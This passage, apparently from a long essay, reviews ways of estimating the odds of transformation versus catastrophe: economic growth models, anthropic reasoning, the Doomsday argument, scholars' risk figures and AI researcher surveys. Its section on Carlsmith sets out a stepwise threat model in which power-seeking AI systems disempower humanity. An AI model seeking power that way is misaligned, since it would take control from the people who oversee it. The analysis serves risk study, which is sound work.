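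Each new mode of growth was more than a hundred times faster than the last. If another speeds growth up by a similar factor, the world economy will double every week or two. Hanson acknowledges that this sounds fantastic, but argues that a similar forecast would have sounded just as strange before farming or industry. His preferred model dates the next transition anywhere from 1976, which has already proved wrong, to 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common.

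He also tested his approach using only data up to 1900. A simpler version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it had the industrial mode taking over around 2060. The more recent evidence is also mixed. Hanson put the doubling time at roughly 15 years when he revised the paper in 2000, but the economy then took 19 years to double again, which is further from 6.3 years.

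Hanson's table also shows how much a base rate can depend on whether it is measured per year or per doubling of the economy. Two transitions in the past 10,000 years amount to about 2% per century. There has also been about one transition for every eight doublings of output. At one doubling every 19 years, the next century would contain just over five doublings. If each doubling carries the same chance of a transition, the probability for the century is about 47%. Measuring by doublings makes more sense if large economies are better at producing breakthroughs, but the 47% still comes from just two transitions.

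### Roodman's explosive model

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, returned to the idea of continuous acceleration in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

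growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B* + δ + random shocks.

Here *y* is gross world product, *s* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ accounts for steady losses, such as lost knowledge. The most important term is *B*, which measures how much the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Without losses or shocks, growth is exponential if *B* is zero and explosive if *B* is positive, as in the models of AI self-improvement.

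Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside losses and shocks, each doubling of output then takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 19 years, the next takes 13 and the one after that takes 9. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into about 60 years, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

Roodman uses the random shocks to simulate thousands of alternative histories, with earlier or later takeoffs. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated histories reach infinite output by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes the equation is right, so it doesn't show how confident anyone should be in an explosion.

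The theory behind the equation is fairly conventional. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, which keeps growth steady. Roodman lets societies invest output in technology, as they do in factories and education. Suppose that over a generation the world doubles its workers, capital, skills and technology. Twice the ordinary inputs, used twice as productively, give four times the output. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple every input, and output then rises ninefold. In models like this, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either grows explosively or shrinks towards zero.

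Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and does not expect output to become infinite. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. He also shows how the same forces could produce a collapse. When he adds natural resources that growth depletes, output shoots up and then falls almost to zero. But he chose the numbers for that simulation rather than estimating them from history, so it shows that a crash is possible but not how likely it is.

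### How much weight the growth record can bear

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before each date and then checking the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so the industrial revolution was faster than a smooth acceleration would imply. Every observation since 1990 has been lower than predicted. The median date of explosion ranges from 2041 to 2060, depending on which early and recent observations he includes. When he applies the model to population instead of output, the median date is 2175.

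*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* raises the more basic objection that there is very little evidence of any long-run acceleration before the industrial revolution. Most premodern growth data are extremely unreliable, and one widely used series for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appears to come from a single source. A one-time jump in growth explains the data at least as well as long-run acceleration does. Yakovenko gives this some support in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, where he finds that population first grew exponentially, then somewhat faster, and entered the pattern von Foerster described only around 1700.

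These criticisms weaken Roodman's model considerably, but they do not make continued steady growth the default. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* replies that if the industrial revolution was a one-time jump to a faster kind of growth, it is reasonable to ask, as Hanson does, whether there could be another.

Recent economic growth favours continuity, but the longer record shows acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output sped up over the past 10,000 years. He thinks economic theory can explain both patterns. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback weakened as people grew richer and had fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic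 growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long trend or the recent one deserves more weight, but adds that machines able to replace human labour could remove the limit that birth rates place on growth.

If that is right, a forecaster's estimate of the chance of another growth explosion should depend heavily on whether AI will replace most human labour, and much less on ancient population estimates. The growth record still makes transformation look more likely than it would if we simply extended the trend of the past 150 years, but it is little help in predicting what would follow. Humanity survived the transitions to farming and industry, but two survivals are compatible with almost any level of risk from the next transition.

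### Whether survivors can trust their own history

All of this evidence comes from a world in which humans survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this can make the past look safer than it was, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow".

Imagine 100 planets with intelligent life, or the beginnings of it. Over some long period, each has a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out life nine times in ten. On average, 50 planets escape the disaster, 5 are hit and recover, and 45 die. When scientists on the 55 living planets later study their own past, they find signs of a disaster on only 5 planets, or 9%. If they took 9% as the true rate, they would underestimate the chance of a disaster more than fivefold.

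The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A second, safer group of 100 planets, where the chance of disaster is only 5%, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the people on one living planet find no disaster in their past and want to know which group their planet is in. Among living planets, 91% of the dangerous group and 99.5% of the safe group have a clean record, so a clean record hardly favours either. But out of all 100 planets in each group, about 50 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones are alive with a clean record, which favours the safe group by almost two to one.

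The central question is whether humanity's survival is evidence about how dangerous its planet is. It seems to be, because survival was less likely on a dangerous planet. An investor who studies only the funds still trading gets a biased sample, because the failed funds were removed before the study began. Humanity did not pick its planet from a list of survivors in this way. It is a single case that could have died out and did not.

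Even people who accept the anthropic shadow need not change their estimate of natural extinction much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the possibility that humans could study their past only after some further step, such as the development of language or science. If this step happens at a random time, the bias at most roughly doubles their upper bounds on the extinction rate, however rare the step is. This is because, under a high extinction rate, nearly all the species that reached science would have reached it early. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the species that succeeded would on average have done so after about 1,000 years, far less than the 200,000 years humans have survived.

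The ceiling fails only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop. In the extreme case, every species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop it, so all observers see a long record of survival however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Signs of modern human behaviour, including art and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but become widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Since the timing varied by more than 100,000 years between human groups, the whole process could probably have gone faster.

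The anthropic shadow is also weak for disasters that many people would survive. If an all-out nuclear war had happened in 1962, historians would probably still be around to record it, so the fact that it didn't happen is fairly ordinary evidence about how likely it was.

Roodman's growth model raises a similar puzzle. When he starts it at one million BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, it gives a 97.8% chance that the human economy never takes off. Humanity may have been lucky, with economists around to study the question only in histories where the economy did take off. Roodman also allows that the model may be incomplete, which seems likelier because it has to treat human economies before and after the development of language as the same kind.

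### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is an attempt to predict extinction using only a person's place in the order of human births. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it and factored it into his own estimate of the risk.

Suppose that about 100 billion humans have been born so far, and that humanity will either end soon, after 200 billion births in total, or flourish and reach 200 trillion. On ordinary evidence, you give the early end a probability of 1%. You then treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Your chance of being the 100-billionth is one in 200 billion if humanity ends early, and one in 200 trillion if it flourishes. That birth rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely under the early end. This changes the odds of an early end from 1:99 to 1,000:99, raising its probability from 1% to about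 91%.

The main reply is that the argument leaves out the fact that you exist. Under what philosophers call the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for a larger population, because a future with 1,000 times as many people has 1,000 times as many chances to include you. If this assumption is correct, your existence first shifts the odds towards the long future by a factor of 1,000. Learning your birth rank then shifts them back by the same factor, so the probability of an early end returns to 1%.

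Bostrom objects that if two theories of the universe explained every observation equally well, but one implied a trillion times as many people, a supporter of self-indication would have to be nearly certain of that theory before anyone did an experiment. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is worse than accepting the Doomsday argument.

The answer also depends on what one counts, which is a practical reason for doubt. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a related argument based on time. If the present is a random moment in the lifespan of a species that is 200,000 years old, the chance that it ends within a century is 100 in 200,100, or 0.05%. If the random draw is over births instead, with about 100 billion people born so far and 13 billion more in the next century at current rates, the chance is 13 in 113, or 11.5%. The results differ by a factor of more than 200, although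 the reasoning is the same. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* reports that mathematicians using only statistics have reached multiple conclusions about the date of extinction.

Anyone who accepts the self-indication reply should leave the ratio of transformation to extinction unchanged, while those who reject it should lower the ratio, though perhaps by less than the 91% figure suggests. The argument counts against futures with enormously many human births, such as a civilisation of trillions spread across many planets. It does not distinguish between a humanity that dies out and one that becomes too different to count as human, since human births stop in both cases. It also has little force against a small posthuman population whose members live for a thousand years and rarely have children.

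## Estimates by individual scholars and small teams, and scenarios without probabilities

Several scholars have relied on judgement to estimate the overall risk, because there is little historical evidence about dangers that are only decades old. Their best-known figures cover different events over different periods, so they are less comparable than they look.

Leslie estimated a 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, partly because of the Doomsday argument. According to Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. In his own book, Rees gives those odds for present civilisation, which could fall without the species dying out. Bostrom estimated at least a 25% chance of existential disaster, with no time limit, and Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The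 legal scholar Richard Posner called the risk of extinction "significant" but gave no number.

| Author | Event | Period | Probability | Risk per century, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Humanity fails to survive | 500 years | 30% | 7% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 17% | 17% |
| Rees | Civilisation fails to survive | to 2100 | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Bostrom | Existential disaster | no limit | at least 25% | unknown |

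The last column is only a rough guide, because few of these authors expect the risk to stay constant. If Leslie thought all the danger lay in the first of his five centuries, his figure for that century would be 30%, well above Ord's.

People who repeat an estimate also tend to change the event it refers to. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* introduces Ord's figure as a one in six chance of humanity "being extinguished this century". But the figure also covers permanent tyranny and a collapse without recovery, so his probability of extinction must be lower.

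### Ord's numbers for both outcomes

Very few authors give a probability for the good outcome as well, but in *The Precipice* Ord gives humanity about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it.

He puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one sixth and the chance of eventual success at one half. The remaining third covers later catastrophes and futures that avoid catastrophe but fall well short of the best. On these figures, humanity's chance of eventual success rises to 60% if it gets through the century.

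Ord's one-in-two estimate for a near-perfect future has no time limit, while his one-in-six estimate for catastrophe covers only a century. A near-perfect future is also much harder to reach than a transformed one, so he could put the probability of transformation far above 50%. The two estimates therefore don't imply that he considers transformation three times as likely as catastrophe.

Ord's two figures show that he expects the danger to fall. At a constant one in six per century, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop below half within four centuries and keep falling. His 50% estimate therefore depends on something like Sagan's time of perils, which Thorstad doubts.

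Ord attributes about ten percentage points of his one in six estimate to AI and about three to engineered pandemics. He bases the AI figure on what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents have a roughly even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. If nearly all the AI risk comes from such agents, his figures imply about a one in five chance that their arrival would lead to catastrophe.

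Ord's estimates also assume that people will respond to the danger. He compares humanity's current course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one in time. Someone who assumed no extra effort would put the risk nearer one in three.

Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose "is to show the right order of magnitude". Even the order of magnitude is open to dispute, since a philosopher who reviewed Ord's book thought that a more sceptical approach to such thin evidence could lead to one in 1,000. For a forecaster who gives transformation a 60% chance, switching from Ord's figure to the sceptical one would raise the ratio of transformation to catastrophe from under 4:1 to 600:1.

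New evidence can change some parts of Ord's total more easily than others. In a later review, he notes that the UN's climate panel has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This makes extreme warming less likely and so lowers the existential risk from climate change. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, which makes up most of the total.

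### How a judgement becomes a number

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about catastrophic and existential risks. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Beard and colleagues rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. Individual opinion scored high only on ease of use. They complain that few authors gave a range or practised estimating their own uncertainty, although a few hours' training makes most people fairly reliable at it. People are routinely overconfident, and the researchers think attaching an author's name to a figure makes this worse.

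An author can improve an estimate by showing the reasoning behind it. One way is to estimate the risk from each threat separately, much as Ord does. Another is to state how far each piece of evidence supports each conclusion. For example, human adaptability might give 30% support to humans surviving another thousand years and 10% to their not surviving, leaving 60% uncommitted. This method distinguishes weak evidence from evidence that supports both conclusions equally, which a single probability cannot do.

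In a reply he summarises in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum argues that many of the surveyed studies estimate how likely a nuclear war or an eruption is, but not how likely it is to destroy civilisation. If the chance of a war is 10% and the chance that it would end civilisation is 5%, the existential risk is 0.5%. The second probability depends on how survivors would cope, which researchers have studied much less.

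Baum also points out that the methods Beard and colleagues rate best are the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept this trade-off but argue that the field could easily improve both the quality and the ease of use of its methods. Their earlier paper supports this, since practising calibration and writing down one's assumptions both take very little effort.

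### Multiplying the steps of an argument

An author can also divide a prediction into steps, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does this for a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would help them. He asks what could happen by 2070:

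| Step, given all the earlier ones | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
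| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The catastrophe he estimates could leave humans alive but without any control over their future.

The table makes it easier to see where two people disagree. A reader who is certain that such systems will exist by 2070, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, would estimate 7.9%. Carlsmith's own estimate is also sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises it to 12%, while subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the argument, estimated more than 77%.

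Carlsmith discusses several ways multiplying probabilities can mislead, one of which is that people may not adjust enough for the earlier steps. For example, his third and fifth steps might both depend on whether AI is hard to control, each having a probability of 70% if it is and 10% if it isn't. If the two cases are equally likely, either step on its own has a probability of 40%. But if the third step comes true, AI is probably hard to control, and the probability of the fifth rises to about 63%. Someone who left it at 40% would report an overall probability of 5% instead of 8%.

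The number of steps in an argument can also affect the answer. If an author is reluctant to go above 90% for any claim, an argument with ten steps can reach at most 35%, and one with twenty steps at most 12%. For the same reason, it matters whether the steps lead to disaster or to survival. Soares objects that survival may itself require several things to go right. If five things must all go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of success and a 67% chance of failure. If the author instead lists five steps to disaster and gives each 80%, the chance of disaster is 33%. Carlsmith tried to guard against these effects by restating his argument with fewer steps and in terms of things going well. However, using fewer steps can hide how many things a prediction requires.

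The most serious problem is that Carlsmith's estimate leaves out other routes to the same outcome. He accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. A system that lacks one of his three properties might still seek power. The total risk from AI would also include deliberate misuse.

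In 2024, seven forecasters from Samotsvety estimated the chances that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave war 23%, natural pandemics 22% and AI 10%. They gave 21% to "the unexpected", meaning anything not on their long list, which included even alien invasion and the shutdown of a simulated universe. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, so these figures are far from probabilities of extinction. But if experienced forecasters think unlisted causes are almost as likely as war to kill that many people, an estimate of disaster that considers only one cause is probably too low.

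Estimates calculated by multiplying probabilities can also differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both were calculated by multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Authors may also distrust the result of multiplying their estimates. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum writer describes multiplying the probabilities of eleven steps to get about 37.5%, finding this far too high, and adjusting it to 3.38% for bias and for factors the steps left out. The adjustment cut the odds about seventeenfold, so the adjusted figure depended at least as much on overall judgement as on the eleven steps. A year later the writer's estimate was 17.42%.

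### A date is not an outcome

Some recent forecasts concern when transformation will come. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In their November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

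The team's main evidence is METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The team calculates that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. It then projects several trends, including the quality of AI systems' research judgement and the share of research tasks they automate. Most of the simple projections point to the second half of 2027, and one points to mid-2028.

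These forecasts have changed quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the team's model assigned a probability of under 4% to the acceleration the team now infers. A surprise this large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that the model was missing something important.

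The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who accepts a 50% chance before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should put the overall chance at 35%. The assumption matters because Lifland and colleagues themselves urge companies to pause or slow down.

More importantly, a forecast of when transformation will come does not show how likely it is to end badly. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Their warning is a reason to think a bad outcome is more likely.

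Accepting the November forecast would bring the first step in Carlsmith's table close to 100%, but this would raise his original result only from 5.1% to 7.9%, because most of the uncertainty is in the later steps. Carlsmith also argues that rapid progress would leave researchers and governments less time to learn from early failures, so anyone who adopts the shorter timeline should probably raise some of the later probabilities too.

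One Samotsvety forecaster put the chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. The forecaster put the chance of AI causing more than a million deaths in a year at about 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not, which gives 40% overall. Because these figures are separate, readers can change one and recalculate the total. They can also see that 12 of the 40 percentage points come from futures without superintelligence, which a forecast of its arrival date would not cover.

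### Scenarios without weights

Many people who study the future professionally do not assign probabilities at all. Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii and a pioneer of futures studies, grouped the stories people tell about the future into four images:

- growth, in which the economy and present institutions keep expanding
- collapse, in which society breaks down, for example through war or the exhaustion of resources
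- discipline, in which people organise society around limits or shared values, often to avoid collapse
- transformation, in which technology or a change in outlook produces a way of life very different from today's

Groups that use the method explore life in each future and ask what they would want to do about it. Dator wants them to take all four seriously, including those they find unlikely or unpleasant. The method can expose assumptions that a forecast would hide. For example, a city that plans only for growth may discover that its pension scheme fails in the other three futures.

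Giving the four images equal attention does not mean giving each a 25% probability. Splitting collapse into recoverable collapse and extinction would make five images, and equal weights would then put the probability of disaster at 40% instead of 25%, without any new evidence. A future that starts as growth could also end as transformation. Bostrom calculated in 2009 that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100.

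Leaving out probabilities can be reasonable. In his reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum says that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. An action that lowers the risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final number, and many make important choices without numbers. A poor estimate can also do harm if people anchor on it.

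Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, go further and call predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They would rely on learning from experience, paying attention to the present and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can build a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand.

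Declining to weight scenarios is much harder when reducing one risk increases another or means giving up a benefit. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that some futurists prefer to map several futures without ranking them, but argue that people trying to prevent existential catastrophe must set priorities. They mention technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. A method for designing viruses might lead to better vaccines or to a deadlier pandemic, and a government cannot decide whether to fund it from descriptions of the two futures alone. A pause in AI development would delay any benefits along with the dangers, so it is far easier to justify at a 20% risk of catastrophe than at 0.1%.

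The government still has to fund the research or refuse, and either way it treats some futures as more likely or more important than others. As Carlsmith puts it, people's actions often express "bets" about the future even without an explicit forecast.

Scenarios can also be a first step towards a probability. In one technique that Beard and colleagues describe, a forecaster imagines a way for humanity to go extinct, judges what share of possible futures it represents, and repeats this until few new extinction scenarios come to mind. Adding up the shares gives an estimate of the total risk. It would make sense to do the same for transformation, because a forecaster who spends much more time imagining disasters than successes will probably find more disasters.

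## Surveys that ask AI researchers about very good and very bad outcomes together

Forecasters can give success and disaster equal attention by considering both in the same question. Several teams have asked AI researchers to divide 100% probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Raising the probability of one outcome means lowering that of another, so readers can compare the two extremes more directly than they could with separate estimates.

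The longest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The 2023 results are still the latest published.

### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded in October 2023. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper two years later.

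The team tried to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, people offered $50 were much more likely to take part than people offered nothing, so the team then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward.

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then gave a probability to each of five kinds of overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The team gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of the best kind and "human extinction" as an example of the worst. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered:

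| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |

The team calculated the median and mean of each row separately. The means add up to 100%, as each person's answers do, but the medians add up to only 75%. For example, suppose three people divide 100% among three outcomes, and each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is then 10%, so the three medians add up to only 30%. The five medians in the table therefore don't describe a typical researcher's beliefs, and they may not match any one person's answers.

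People also misread the 5%. It means that the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, not that 5% of researchers expect one. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains this about the same median in the 2022 survey.

The median probability of an extremely good outcome is twice that of an extremely bad one, and the mean is about 2.6 times as high. The two good categories together have a mean probability of 52%, compared with 27% for the two bad ones, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1.

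### Most optimists also take the worst outcome seriously

In 2023, 64% of the AI researchers surveyed gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

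Optimists who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance made up about a third of all respondents (48% of the 68% who were optimists). Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, more than half of that group were optimists overall. Reports that most AI researchers see a real risk of disaster and reports that most are optimistic may therefore describe many of the same people.

Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 poll in which the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, similar to the 68% in the larger survey, and 17% were pessimistic. This simpler question did not measure how likely the professors thought extinction was, so one who gave extinction a 10% chance and a good future 70% could reasonably have answered "somewhat optimistic".

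Nevertheless, 55% of the 671 respondents to a question about public concern thought other people's worries about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents could believe this and still think there are good reasons to worry.

### How the answers have changed

In 2016, respondents' median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. The medians were 10% and 5% in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also gives the averages for 2016 and 2022. The table compares these surveys with two by other teams.

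| Survey | Extremely good, median | Extremely bad, median | Extremely good, mean | Extremely bad, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | – | – | 24% | 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 20% | 5% | 27% | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 5% | 23% | 9% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell by half, but the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. The typical researcher became much less hopeful about such an outcome, but enough strong optimists remained to keep the mean up.

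The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, even though opinion changed considerably. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave this outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median didn't reflect this change because most people probably answer in round numbers, which keeps it at 5% for a long time before it jumps. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The median would have doubled to 10% if that share had been just over two percentage points higher.

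In 2023, the share giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Part of the fall could be due to who finished the survey. Only 559 of the 738 participants in 2022 answered the question, while nearly everyone did in 2023. But even if everyone who didn't answer had put the worst outcome at zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 figure. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two held very similar views to the full sample.

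Over the same year, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but as a group they did not become more worried about how it would turn out. This is a little surprising, because people often argue that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving less time to prepare.

#### Two surveys by other teams

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used an earlier version of the five-outcome question. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. Their definition of HLMI was much easier to meet, since a machine needed only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They added "existential catastrophe" as an example for the worst category but gave no example for the best one.

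The average answers varied widely between the groups:

| Group | Responses | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 28% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 31% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 20% | 8% |

The overall ratio of 24% to 18%, or 1.3 to 1, depends heavily on how many people from each group answered. The most-cited authors gave a ratio of 2.5 to 1, close to the 2.6 to 1 in the 2023 survey, but only 29 of them answered. The two groups with the highest estimates of catastrophe had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised.

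Some people also refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three answers are far too few to rule this out.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. Of the 2,652 people they contacted in 2019, 524 took part. The median probability was 20% for a very good outcome and 2% for a very bad one, a ratio of 10 to 1 and by far the most favourable in any of these surveys. AI Impacts warns against comparing these figures directly with those from 2016 and 2022, because Zhang's team changed the wording of many questions and the definition of HLMI. With medians this small, modest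 differences in wording or sample could produce much of the gap, so it may not mean that researchers became less worried after 2016 and more worried again by 2022.

### What the five-outcome question measures

All these surveys ask what happens if HLMI exists. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would very probably transform the world, at least once people used them widely. The surveys therefore come close to assuming transformation and asking how it turns out.

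The answers can therefore serve as an estimate of *q*, the share of transformations that end in catastrophe in the earlier worked example. With that example's hazard rates and the 2023 mean of 9% as *q*, a good ending is about three times as likely as a bad one. With *q* at 50%, as some respondents put it, a bad ending is about 1.4 times as likely as a good one.

The same surveys included a more direct question about how much would change. In 2023, 298 people estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. The 80% median is 16 times the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, while the median for an extremely good outcome is only twice that 5%. The first ratio is larger because a tenfold speed-up is compatible with all five outcomes,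 including the worst.

#### Dangers that come before HLMI

The question about outcomes does not cover a nuclear war or pandemic that destroys civilisation before HLMI exists. The survey's question about when HLMI will arrive also leaves out such events, because it tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Multiplying the two sets of answers would therefore not produce a complete forecast.

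For example, suppose a forecaster accepts the 2023 means and thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI eventually arrives, a 5% chance that some other catastrophe permanently ends civilisation first, and a 15% chance that neither happens. Her probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI is then about 18%, and her probability of catastrophe is about 12% (7% from HLMI plus 5% from other causes). The ratio of good to bad falls from 2.6:1 to about 1.5:1.

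The ratio falls because the forecaster has added disasters that do not involve AI. Changing only the probability of HLMI would leave the ratio the same, because it raises or lowers both extremes in proportion. In principle she should also add good futures that do not depend on HLMI, such as one in which medicine greatly extends healthy life, and these would raise the ratio.

#### Two ends that do not match

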